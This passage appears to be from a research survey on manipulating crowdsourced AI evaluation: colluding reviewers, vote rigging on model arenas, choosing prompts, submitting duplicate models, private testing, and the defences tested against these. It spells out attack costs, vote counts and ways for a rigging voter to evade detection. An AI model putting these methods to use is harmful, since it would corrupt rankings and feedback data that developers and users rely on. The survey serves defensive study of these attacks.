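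One likely reason is that few of the clicks were malicious. Xu and colleagues found that people in adversarial conversations still gave mostly genuine feedback. In those conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the answers that users had liked and 77% of the answers that had no feedback. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. Adversarial behavior toward a chatbot is therefore a poor reason to discard someone's votes.

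There was plenty of disagreement that trolling can't easily explain. Crowdworkers rated as good 53% of the answers that users had marked as nonsensical. Filtering by user score can remove people who are consistently wrong, but it can't do much about disagreement spread across the whole crowd.

The feedback was still useful when combined with paid labels. Meta used a reward model trained on both, along with existing safety datasets, to improve its chatbot. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new version's responses as good, up from 85.3%.

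### When the reviewers are the trolls

Peer moderation assumes that honest reviewers outnumber hostile ones on each item. Having an honest majority in the whole project isn't enough, because any three reviewers can include two hostile ones by chance. If a share p of reviewers are colluding and the software picks three at random, the colluders have a majority with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers cases with exactly two colluders, and the second covers cases with three. Adding reviewers lowers the risk only while colluders are a minority.

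| Colluders among reviewers | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When 10% of reviewers are colluders, three reviewers per message work well, and about 28 of 1,000 abusive messages would pass. At 30% colluders, nearly eight times as many would pass, and even with seven reviewers per message, more than 10% would still pass. Trolls who don't know each other but each approve anything offensive have the same effect as an organised group.

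The harm trolls can do depends on their share of the reviews, so a few very active trolls, or one person with many accounts, can be as dangerous as a large group. Languages with few contributors are especially exposed. Thirty of OpenAssistant's 35 languages averaged fewer than 1,000 messages each. If a language has 20 active reviewers, six colluders among them can form a majority in about a fifth of its three-person reviews.

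The calculation also assumes that colluders can't choose what they review, which wasn't always true in OpenAssistant. The project automatically deleted any reply with more than four red flags, so five accounts acting together could have removed a good one.

Random selection protects against organisers as well as volunteers. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that whoever assigns the reviews can skew a trained model even if every reviewer is honest. The researchers used a dataset in which 104 people had judged the safety of the same chatbot responses, and simulated a project in which each person judged only three. They used people's past judgments to predict who was most likely to call each response unsafe, and assigned the reviews accordingly. Every response still had three reviewers, with the same balance of men and women as before.

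In one version of the test, the share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%. In another, which divided the same data differently, it rose only from 0% to 5%, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. In a separate test with ratings of road hazards in videos, Liu and colleagues reduced the organiser's influence by setting some of the assignments with a rule that ignored past judgments.

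## How votes, prompts and submissions can distort an arena

An arena has no reviewers, so someone who wants to raise a model's rank can vote for it directly. The main obstacle is that the site hides the models' names until after the vote. People can also change a ranking without casting dishonest votes, by influencing which prompts are used or which models take part.

### Recognising unnamed models

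Hiding models' names gives limited protection because models have recognisable habits of wording. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with Arena's developers to test how well an attacker could exploit these habits. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models, then trained simple classifiers to pick out one target model's answers. Classifiers that used only how often each word appeared correctly classified 92% to 96% of answers to ordinary English prompts. Those that used only length got 63% to 78% right, compared with 50% for guessing. With the best prompts for each model, accuracy exceeded 95%. Building such a detector cost about $440.

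Half of the answers in these tests came from the target, which makes the task look easier than it would be on the site. If an arena lists 129 models and shows them equally often, a given model appears in about 1.6% of comparisons. In 10,000 comparisons, an attacker would see the target about 155 times and recognise it about 147 times. But if the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the other comparisons, it would produce about 490 false alarms, and most of the attacker's votes would go to the wrong models. Those votes would scatter over many models and mostly add noise, so the attack could still work, but much less precisely than "95% accuracy" suggests.

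Choosing the prompt also helps the attacker. Fleisig and colleagues tried to recognise models from their answers to prompts that ordinary Arena users had written. Their most confident guesses were right more than 80% of the time for most open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, but only 40% to 50% of the time for OpenAI's GPT models. Random guesses would have been right 25% of the time.

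### Voting for one model

To estimate how many false votes an attacker would need, Huang, Nasr and colleagues ran simulations on 1.7 million past Arena votes. The simulated attacker requested comparisons, voted for the target model when the detector found it, and otherwise left without voting. The researchers counted votes separately from interactions, which included the comparisons the attacker left without voting.

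| Model | Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 66 interactions for every vote, because the attacker had to wait for the site to select Claude. That ratio is almost exactly what chance would give with 129 models, which suggests that the vote counts leave out false alarms. Including them would have added thousands of votes.

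LLaMA, the last-ranked model, was easier to lift mainly because it started with only 2,443 votes, while Claude had 47,703. The attacker added 16% to LLaMA's votes and 7% to Claude's. The gaps between neighbouring scores also matter. Claude needed only 322 votes to pass the model just above it, but 2,367 to reach third place.

Completing 206,000 interactions at one a minute would take 143 days without a break, so an attacker would need automation or many helpers. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues showed that automated voting was possible on the live site. They submitted a small batch of votes, all ties to avoid favouring any model.

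They also noticed that about a fifth of the answers in that batch came from two models that became public two days later. The site apparently shows new models more often to collect enough votes on them. If a model appeared in 20% of comparisons instead of 1.6%, an attacker could cast 3,127 votes for it in about 16,000 interactions. New models also start with few votes, so each false vote counts for more. A model's rank is therefore easiest to rig around its launch, when developers most want a good result to announce.

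In a separate simulation, Zhao and colleagues let an attacker judge a share of the comparisons in Arena's 55,000-vote dataset. The attacker voted for the target model whenever a detector recognised it.

| Model | Original rank | 1% of votes | 5% of votes | 10% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 23 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 36 | 32 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 34 | 34 | 29 |

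Rigged votes move a model's rating much further than the same number of random votes. Turning a tenth of an average model's comparisons into wins raises its win rate from 50% to 55%, which adds 35 rating points, while random votes shift it by about 4 points in either direction. Rigging 1% of comparisons adds only 3 or 4 points, and one model fell two places. The detector wrongly flagged 10% to 13% of other models' answers as the target's, so some of the attacker's votes probably went to rival models.

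### Votes between other models

A vote between two models can change the rank of a third, as the earlier example with models A, B and C showed. In the simulations by Min and colleagues, the attacker therefore tries to recognise both models in every comparison, even when neither is the target. It then votes for one of the models, votes for a tie or doesn't vote, whichever most helps the target catch up with the model just above it.

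Min and colleagues also used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Over 20,000 new comparisons, an attacker who voted only when the target model appeared raised it by about 4 places on average, while one who used every comparison raised it by about 10. Min and colleagues call all 20,000 comparisons votes, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues would call them interactions. The target appeared in only about 310 of them, so the first attacker cast roughly 310 votes for it. The second attacker needs far fewer interactions for a given gain but casts many more false votes.

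These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models it is judging. When the researchers hid the names in half of the comparisons, the stronger attack still raised a target that started in 92nd place by 4 to 6 places. The target rose 5 or 6 places even when it never appeared, which is the clearest evidence that votes between other models affect a model's rank. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

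Gains were smaller in a more realistic simulation with 25 models, about 23,000 votes and a trained classifier to recognise the models. The stronger attack gained about 5 places on average when the attacker had the full record of past votes, and about 3 when it had only the published scores. The simpler attack gained just under 2, even with perfect recognition. The classifier also correctly identified 328 of 360 answers that three models gave on the real site.

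Min and colleagues assumed that a real attacker would have only the published scores. LMArena later promised to release every vote behind the leaderboard, which could give an attacker the data needed for the more effective version of the attack.

Fleisig and colleagues tested a rule that needs much less calculation, in which the attacker votes for the target model if it appears and otherwise votes for the worse answer. Voting for worse answers tends to pull down strong rivals. They applied the rule to about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models, allowing the attacker up to 10,000 votes. It raised models by up to 15 places and could bring 15 of them into the top five. A slower method, which recalculated the scores to choose each vote, raised models by up to 20 places but brought only eight into the top five.

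They explain these results by the link to the Borda count, which follows from the way the Bradley-Terry model fits its scores. At the best-fitting scores, each model's actual number of wins equals the number the formula predicts:

wins_i = Σ_j n_ij × P(i beats j)

Here n_ij is the number of times models i and j have met, and the sum runs over all of i's opponents. If every pair has met equally often, a model with a higher score also has more total wins, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by total wins, which is what the Borda count does. Arena's extra weight for rarely shown pairs should keep the two rankings close.

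A rival's total therefore falls whenever it loses, no matter which opponent beats it. Fleisig and colleagues note that researchers have documented voters exploiting this in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections.

### Sincere votes on chosen prompts

The Borda count adds up wins on all prompts, so people can help a model by asking about whatever it does best and then voting honestly, even if they can't tell which model wrote which answer. GPT-4's lead over Llama 2, for example, was far larger on programming a game than on film recommendations.

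In a test, Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 comparisons in the language where each model ranked highest. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core climbed from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Adding as few as 500 prompts moved some models.

These gains may be too large, because the researchers added copies of existing comparisons instead of collecting new ones. Some languages had as few as 20 comparisons. A model could do well in 20 by luck, and copying them hundreds of times would turn that luck into a solid lead. The lead would probably shrink with new prompts in the same language. In the researchers' analysis, the gain tended to be larger when the model's best language had fewer comparisons, as one would expect if luck played a part.

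But luck is unlikely to explain everything. The researchers also divided prompts by whether they called for creativity, mathematics, specialist knowledge or complex reasoning, and still found gains of up to 14 places. A surge of creative prompts might also be harder to notice than a surge of Hungarian ones.

A crowd with shared interests can skew the prompts in the same way without meaning to. Fleisig and colleagues add that the bias can spread if developers later reuse the prompts to test other models.

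### Sincere votes on added models

Adding a model can also change the order of the models already there. Suppose 100 voters rank the models, and each model gets a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. When the only models are A and B, 55 voters prefer B, so B leads by 55 points to 45. Someone then adds a third model, C. The 45 voters who prefer A rank the models A, C, B, and the other 55 rank them B, A, C. A now leads B by 145 points to 110, although no voter has changed their preference between the two.

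| Model | Points from 45 voters | Points from 55 voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 55 | 145 |
| B | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| C | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Adding C moves A into first place, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Everyone prefers A to C, but 45 people prefer C to B, so adding C helps A more than it helps B.

For each target model in the Arena data, Fleisig and colleagues looked for the existing model whose presence most helped the target's ranking, then added ten copies of that model. Most gains were between 1 and 7 places, but one model rose from 19th to 4th. Combining added models with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places.

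That last figure is an extreme case. Only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places from the combination, compared with 23 from the slower method of false voting. The added models also came with copies of the original model's results, including any lucky wins and losses. An average model in the dataset took part in about 3,600 comparisons, so ten copies would add about 36,000, more than a third of the original dataset. On a real site, an attacker would have to get the operators to accept ten such models and then wait for visitors to vote on them, and the results would be less predictable.

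Even without manipulation, a model's rank also depends partly on which other models are on the leaderboard. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one developer's family of models at a time, other models moved by up to four places. Removing the same number of comparisons at random produced some of this movement, but not all of it.

Shifting a larger leaderboard takes proportionally more votes. In samples from a quarter to twice the size of the original dataset, changing the same percentage of votes produced about the same gain. If this holds for Arena's text leaderboard, matching an attack that used 10,000 of 100,000 votes would take about 920,000 of today's 9.2 million. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are much closer in size to the dataset in the experiment and so are much easier targets.

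### Submitting the same model more than once

A developer that cares only about its best rank can also benefit from submitting copies of its own model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each copy to a lottery ticket. Identical models receive different votes, so their measured scores differ by chance, and more copies give the developer more chances at a high score. If ten companies each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first, but if one of them submits five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

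Adding a copy also adds a competitor, which can raise or lower the other scores. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small with many models and many votes per pair. Under those conditions, another copy helps any developer whose model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning. Their proof assumes that voters are honest and follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the problem comes from limited data, not bad voting.

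To estimate the size of the gains, the researchers treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. Some models rose by seven places or more with a single added copy. Each further copy helped, but less than the one before. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had met 30 times or fewer on average. Models in a tight cluster benefited most, because a few extra points could move them past several others. Such clusters are common, and Hays and colleagues note that Arena's top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time.

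An arena could reject exact copies, but developers routinely have several nearly identical versions from the same training run. Distinguishing these from genuine new releases would be difficult because the arena's operators often have access only to a model's answers.

### Private testing and selective publication

In private testing, a developer tries several unreleased models under code names and publishes only the one it likes best. The weaker results stay hidden, whereas everyone can see them when copies are on a public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* brought private testing to wide attention in 2025. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena.

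The researchers analysed about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. Using comparisons they collected from the site between January and March 2025, they identified ten private models from Google and 27 from Meta, which tested all of them shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's image leaderboard. They found no private models from academic labs.

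They also tried this themselves in March 2025, submitting two copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the uncertainty ranges of the identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with each other. This is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can publish the higher of two scores gains from this uncertainty. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is harder to attribute to chance and probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

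The main disagreement is over how much private testing can raise a score. The answer depends on how widely the measured scores of the tested versions vary. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of them will on average exceed the mean by a fixed multiple of the standard deviation:

| Versions tested | Best score above the mean, in standard deviations | If the standard deviation is 5 points | If it is 27 points |
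|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points | 42 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9 points | 50 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 points | 61 points |

LMArena calculates a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, close to what luck alone would produce with that many votes. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger gains, but the paper's figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from ten versions in the summary and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. Even the smaller gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, so the versions must differ in quality as well as luck.

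LMArena fairly objects that the researchers chose the amount of variation in the simulation arbitrarily, but LMArena's own figure seems to leave out any real differences between versions. The 38-point gap suggests these differences can be much larger than 5 points, although it comes from only one pair of models.

A lead gained by luck fades as new votes arrive, while a real advantage remains. A lucky 11-point bonus after 3,000 votes would shrink to about 5.5 points after another 3,000, and to 1 point after another 30,000. By then the developer may already have announced its result. LMArena considers private testing beneficial because it helps developers find their best models. But "best" here means best liked by Arena's voters, and a company that tests 27 versions is more likely to find what they like than one that tests a single version.

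LMArena and the researchers also disagreed on several other points:

| Subject | *The Leaderboard Illusion* | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private testing | An unstated policy favoured a few companies | Any developer can test as many models as capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024 |
| Share of comparison data | 61.4% for proprietary models, 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones | Open models had 40.9% |
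| How often models appear | Up to 34% of a day's comparisons for one Google or OpenAI model, but at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka | The site shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, whoever made them |
| Retired models | 205 of 243 had almost stopped appearing, but only 47 were on the official list | The site will mark retired models clearly |
| Training on arena data | Raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% | Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and a model as judge, so the result doesn't apply to Arena itself |

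The disagreement over data shares is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8%, which covered only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, the researchers' figure was 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%.

The dispute over access is harder to settle. LMArena says that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two or three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is evidence that testing was not reserved for a few favored companies, but several of Cohere's tests were part of the researchers' experiment. Even a policy open to everyone can mainly benefit companies that know about it and have dozens of versions to submit. LMArena promised to state that every developer may test several versions. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score as provisional until the model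 had received 2,000 new votes after release.

The training result is weaker evidence about Arena than its size suggests, for the reason LMArena gives. But Arena-Hard's questions come from Arena, and the researchers report a 98.6% correlation between the Arena-Hard and Arena rankings. The experiment makes it plausible that companies with more Arena data can train models that do better there. The researchers found little benefit on other tasks, so a higher Arena score gained this way might not mean a generally better model.

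Retiring models can also affect the ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in their NeurIPS 2025 slides that the mix of prompts changes over time. A retired model's score reflects the questions people asked while it was active, so comparing it with a newer model can be misleading. If too few comparisons connect older models with newer ones, the formula can't place the two groups reliably on one scale. The slides repeat their paper's main findings, including the 61.4% share for proprietary models and the experiment with identical copies, so LMArena's reply had not changed the researchers' overall view.

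### How narrow the margins are

All these methods work better when models' scores are close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, measured how few votes can separate first place from second. They searched for the votes whose removal would change the order most, then refitted the scores without them. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes (0.003%) replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

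The two deleted votes recorded losses by the second-placed model to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The formula had given it a high probability of winning each time, so each loss lowered its score more than a loss to an equally rated model would have. Both votes may still have been honest and careful, because a weak model sometimes gives the better answer.

| Source of comparisons | Removed to change first place | Share of total |
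|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, judged by experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Basketball results are also sensitive, so the problem isn't limited to chatbots or volunteer voters. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it used experts and carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compared only six models, and with so few, the gaps between the top models are likely to be wider.

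The test looks for the most damaging deletions possible. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, and an attacker can't normally delete other people's votes. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, so their order carried very little information.

Changing the leader of today's text leaderboard would take more than two votes. If a model's opponents are about as strong as it is, adding k false wins to its n existing votes raises its score by roughly

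points gained = 348 × k / n

A second-placed model with 43,000 votes, the average, would need about 870 false wins to close the seven-point gap with the leader in late November 2026. That is similar to the 696 votes that Huang, Nasr and colleagues needed to lift the second-placed model to first in their simulation. A newer model in second place with 5,000 votes would need only about 100. The attacker would still have to find the model in enough comparisons and get the votes past the site's checks.

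### Whether anyone has done it

None of the studies cited here, the latest from November 2026, documents a real campaign to rig an arena's votes. In January 2025, Huang, Nasr and colleagues published a statement from Chatbot Arena's operators that they knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is some reassurance, but the operators could report only what they had noticed, and a careful attacker would try to look like an ordinary voter. The statement also came before much of the growth in betting on the rankings.

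The researchers who tested false votes, chosen prompts and added models used copies of past data or simulated votes, because attacking the live ranking would have harmed its users. Their results show how the scores would change if the false votes counted, but not how many of those votes would pass the site's checks.

Selective publication, by contrast, is a documented practice, and Arena's rules allowed it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also warns that the version of a model on the leaderboard may differ from the one available to the public. It cites press coverage of Llama 4 Maverick, where Meta submitted an experimental version and released a different one.

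None of these studies trained a reward model on rigged arena votes, so there is no direct evidence of how such votes would affect training. A reward model is trained on the text of the answers, not the names of the models, so consistent false votes for one model might train it to score that model's style higher. Votes between other models are useful for changing a ranking, but they might have no such consistent effect on a reward model, because the attacker chooses them to move scores rather than to favour a particular kind of answer.

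## Which protections have worked on voting platforms

No published study shows a protection stopping a real attack on an arena. In simulations, several protections made vote rigging more expensive or reduced its effect, but most were much less effective once the attacker adapted. A site can raise the cost of each false vote, look for the people who cast them, discard suspicious votes or change the formula that turns votes into scores.

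### Raising the cost of an attack

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price per account + N × price per action + cost of the detector

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. The detector, which recognises the target model's answers, costs $440 for 200 prompts. That is $2.20 per prompt, which pays for 50 answers from each of 30 models. Without protections, one account is enough and each action is nearly free, so the attack costs little more than $440.

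An action can mean either a vote or any interaction, whether or not it includes a vote, and the cost depends heavily on which is counted. Lifting Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 206,000 interactions but only 3,127 votes. The table shows how much each protection would add to the $440 cost. The prices of accounts and CAPTCHAs are illustrative assumptions.

| Protection | If it covers every interaction | If it covers only votes |
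|---|---|---|
| 50 actions per account, at $0.50 per account | $2,060 | $32 |
| A CAPTCHA for each action, at $0.002 each | $412 | $6 |
| A new prompt for each action, at $2.20 each | $453,200 | $6,879 |

Requiring people to log in makes it harder for an attacker to create many accounts, because each one needs its own email address, phone number or social media profile. Most honest visitors already have one of these. But some would leave rather than log in, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

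Requiring login could deter a small gambler even if accounts are cheap. In the earlier betting example, rigging raised the expected payout by $1,000, less than half the $2,060 cost of the accounts. But that cost would hardly matter to a company launching a major model. With 50 interactions per account, each account would have to cost about $110 for login to add as much to the cost of rigging as the new prompts do.

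Stricter limits also raise the cost of an attack. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on ordinary use, such as the median. The 1.67 million votes in their data came from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each. A limit of three interactions per account would raise an attacker's total cost for accounts to about $34,000, but it would also stop the site's most active honest voters from contributing more. A limit per network address needs no login, but everyone at a university may share one address.

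CAPTCHAs, tests meant to tell people from software, add the least in this calculation because commercial services solve them for a small fee. They may still stop crude bots, but the paper doesn't measure how many.

Requiring new prompts looks like by far the strongest protection, but the $453,200 estimate depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that the site enforces the rule on every interaction. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose rejecting repeated prompts, or giving them less weight, only when the site updates its ranking. Comparisons without votes never reach the ranking, so the rule would not affect them and would add only about $6,900 to an attacker's costs.

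The other assumption, that each new prompt needs its own detector, didn't hold when Min and colleagues tried their 25-model classifier on the real site. The classifier identified 161 of 180 answers to prompts outside its training set, compared with 167 of 180 for prompts in it. The training set had 4,000 prompts per model, and collecting the answers would cost at most about $260 if they were as long as those in the $2.20 estimate. Recognising hundreds of models would be harder, but the cost doesn't have to rise by $2.20 with every prompt.

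A developer promoting its own model may not need a classifier, because it can recognise the model's answers from its records or from a hidden statistical mark in the text. Huang, Nasr and colleagues also concede that no site could fully stop an attacker with enough money to hire many real people.

### Looking for unusual voters

A site can also compare each person's votes with those of ordinary users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues use past votes to estimate how likely an honest person would be to cast each vote, then multiply the probabilities:

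L = P(vote 1) × P(vote 2) × … × P(vote n)

T = −2 ln L

A high T means an unlikely set of votes. The site simulates many honest voters and flags anyone whose T is so high that fewer than 1% of the simulated voters reach it.

Suppose that in every comparison a person sees, ordinary voters choose the stronger model 70% of the time. The test then flags people who choose the weaker model too often:

| Votes cast | Votes for the weaker model needed to be flagged | Random voters flagged | Honest voters flagged |
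|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cannot be flagged | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 42 | 96% | 0.7% |

Three votes are too few to flag someone at a 1% error rate, because 2.7% of honest voters would choose the weaker model all three times. So the test doesn't work on the average Arena visitor. It works on people who vote often, including apathetic ones, but an attacker with many accounts may cast only a few votes from each. If all 477,322 users had voted often enough to be tested, it could flag nearly 4,800 honest people.

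Attackers can pass the test more easily because the ranking is public. In comparisons that don't include their target, they can follow the published ranking and look like ordinary voters, whereas voting at random would soon make them stand out. In simulations by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, following the ranking was enough to avoid detection easily.

Min and colleagues tried the same test on their own attacks. It detected random voting and the strongest attack, which uses the full record of past votes to choose each false one. But when the attacker cast about 20% of its votes as an ordinary user would, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its gain in rank. The version that used only the published scores was hard to detect even without any adaptation. This result is more worrying because anyone can see the published scores.

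### Publishing slightly wrong scores

To catch attackers who copy the ranking, Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose adding random noise to the published scores while keeping the true ones private. Attackers who follow the published ranking will then repeat its errors. The site compares two explanations of a person's votes:

Λ = P(votes if the person follows the published scores) / P(votes if the person is honest)

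If both probabilities are correct, no other test catches more attackers for the same rate of false alarms. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.

Suppose model A truly leads model B by 50 points, but the site publishes scores that put B ahead by 50. The true scores give B a 43% chance of winning, and the published ones give it 57%. Someone following the published scores is then 1.33 times as likely as an honest voter to vote for B. One such vote is weak evidence, but someone following the published scores would be 100 times as likely as an honest voter to cast sixteen in a row on pairs with errors of the same size.

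In the simulations, more noise made copied votes easier to detect but moved models further from their true ranks. Only 34 points separate first place from fifteenth on Arena's leaderboard, so errors like the one in the example would scramble the order of the leading models even with moderate noise.

Noise would also be hard to combine with openness, because anyone could recalculate the true scores if the site released all its votes. The method also assumes that attackers rely on the published ranking. An attacker who judged the other models' answers on their merits would look like an ordinary voter, because those votes would be honest.

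### Suspending repetitive voters

Min and colleagues tested a rule against the simplest attack, in which a person votes for the target model and skips every other comparison. The site checked for long runs of the same choice, counting a skip as a choice, and ignored the person's next 200 votes if a run grew too long. This removed 80% of the attack's gain in rank, even when the rule allowed runs of up to 100.

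That is the largest reduction in any of these tests, and a limit of 100 should affect few honest people. But it works only against an attacker who keeps making the same choice, and Min and colleagues note that the attacker can avoid it by casting random votes between other models.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest a related measure, preventing people from viewing many comparisons without voting. In tests by Min and colleagues, an attacker who skipped comparisons that didn't include the target raised it by five places. The gain fell to two places when the attacker declared ties instead of skipping, and to three when it voted at random, but stayed at five when it voted as ordinary users do. These results suggest that forcing people to vote would weaken careless attacks but not those that imitate ordinary voting.

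Requiring a vote before the next question could also lower the quality of data from honest visitors. Many visitors never vote, and some of them would probably click at random if they had to.

Fleisig and colleagues also propose looking for voters whose choices almost always help the same model, since honest votes should sometimes hurt it. They haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that it would be difficult if attackers spread their votes across a group or rigged only some of them.

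### Discarding improbable votes

If attackers use many accounts, a site can judge individual votes instead of voters. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a vote when the winner's predicted chance of winning was too low. The table shows how many places the target rose from 92nd despite the filter.

| Discard wins with a predicted chance below | Attack using all past votes | Attack using published scores | Attack voting only when the target appears |
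|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 places | 9 places | 5 places |
| 15% | 9 places | 9 places | 5 places |
| 20% | 8 places | 9 places | 5 places |
| 25% | 7 places | 8 places | 4 places |
| 30% | 6 places | 7 places | 3 places |

Even at the strictest setting, the two stronger attacks gained six and seven places. The filter doesn't catch false votes between evenly matched models, because either model could plausibly win. At the 30% setting, it acts only when one model leads the other by about 147 points or more, so it would catch no false votes between the top fifteen models on Arena's text leaderboard, where they would matter most.

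This limited protection would require deleting many honest votes. Suppose 1,000 people compare two models and honest voters prefer the weaker one 25% of the time. If 40 of the 1,000 are attackers who always choose the weaker model, it gets 40 false votes and 240 honest ones. The filter deletes all 280, so six of every seven deleted votes are honest.

The remaining 720 votes all favour the stronger model. The Bradley-Terry formula needs the votes for the weaker model to measure the gap between the two, and without them the estimated gap grows. A group that makes up a tenth of the voters could unanimously prefer the weaker model and have no effect on the comparison. A new model with an unfairly low early score would also lose some of the wins it needed to recover.

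The two votes that decided first place in the 57,477-vote dataset described earlier were upsets of this kind. Deleting such votes automatically could make a ranking less sensitive to a few unusual results, but the voters may have been right about those answers. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* lists gentler suggestions from the researchers who found those votes, such as letting people state how confident they are or having mediators review ratings. These could reduce the effect of honest mistakes, but stated confidence would do little against rigging because attackers can claim to be certain.

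### Changing how votes count

Checks on voters can't stop someone from adding models to the leaderboard or choosing prompts that favour one model, because the votes may all be sincere. Fleisig and colleagues therefore propose changing the scoring.

To limit the effect of added models, they give less weight to wins by models that do badly overall. They first rank the models by how many others each one beats head-to-head. A win by the model in place r then has the weight

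w = (1 − β) + β/r

where β sets the strength of the change. At β = 0, all wins count equally, as in the ordinary formula. At β = 1, a win by the tenth-placed model counts a tenth as much as a win by the first. This is called harmonic weighting. If someone adds copies of a weak model because it sometimes beats a rival, those wins now do the rival less harm.

| β | Largest gain from added models | Average gain | Pairs of models in a different order |
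|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0% |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | 0.4% |
| 0.50 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 2.7% |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 7.4% |

The last column, calculated from the published rank correlations, compares the new ranking with the ordinary one before any attack. Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly raises the average gain. It also reverses the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs among the 55 models. Setting β to 0.50 looks like a reasonable alternative because it lowers both the largest and the average gain and changes the original order less. Full harmonic weighting does worse than 0.75 on every measure.

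Fleisig and colleagues also cite research on real elections in Kiribati and in Nauru, which uses a harmonic version of the Borda count. People have tried similar tactics in both countries, but the tactics seem far less effective in Nauru. However, voters there rank all the candidates, while an arena has to estimate each model's rank from scattered comparisons. Fleisig and colleagues haven't tested harmonic weighting against false votes or chosen prompts.

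One suggested protection against prompts chosen to favor a model is to group similar prompts and give each group equal weight. Suppose a model wins 50% of 9,000 comparisons in English and 80% of 1,000 in Hungarian, for an overall win rate of 53%. If supporters add 9,000 Hungarian prompts and the model wins 80% of those too, its overall win rate rises to about 66%. With each language weighted equally, the rate is 65% both before and after the addition.

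| Method | Before the added prompts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Count every vote equally | 53% | 66% |
| Give each language equal weight | 65% | 65% |
| Hold English at 90% and Hungarian at 10% | 53% | 53% |

Equal weighting stops the flood of prompts from having any effect, but it gives Hungarian half the total weight from the start. Fixed shares avoid this, though somebody has to choose them. Under both methods, voters in a group with very few votes each have a lot of influence, including any dishonest ones. Supporters could also concentrate on one kind of question within a group, such as creative writing in English.

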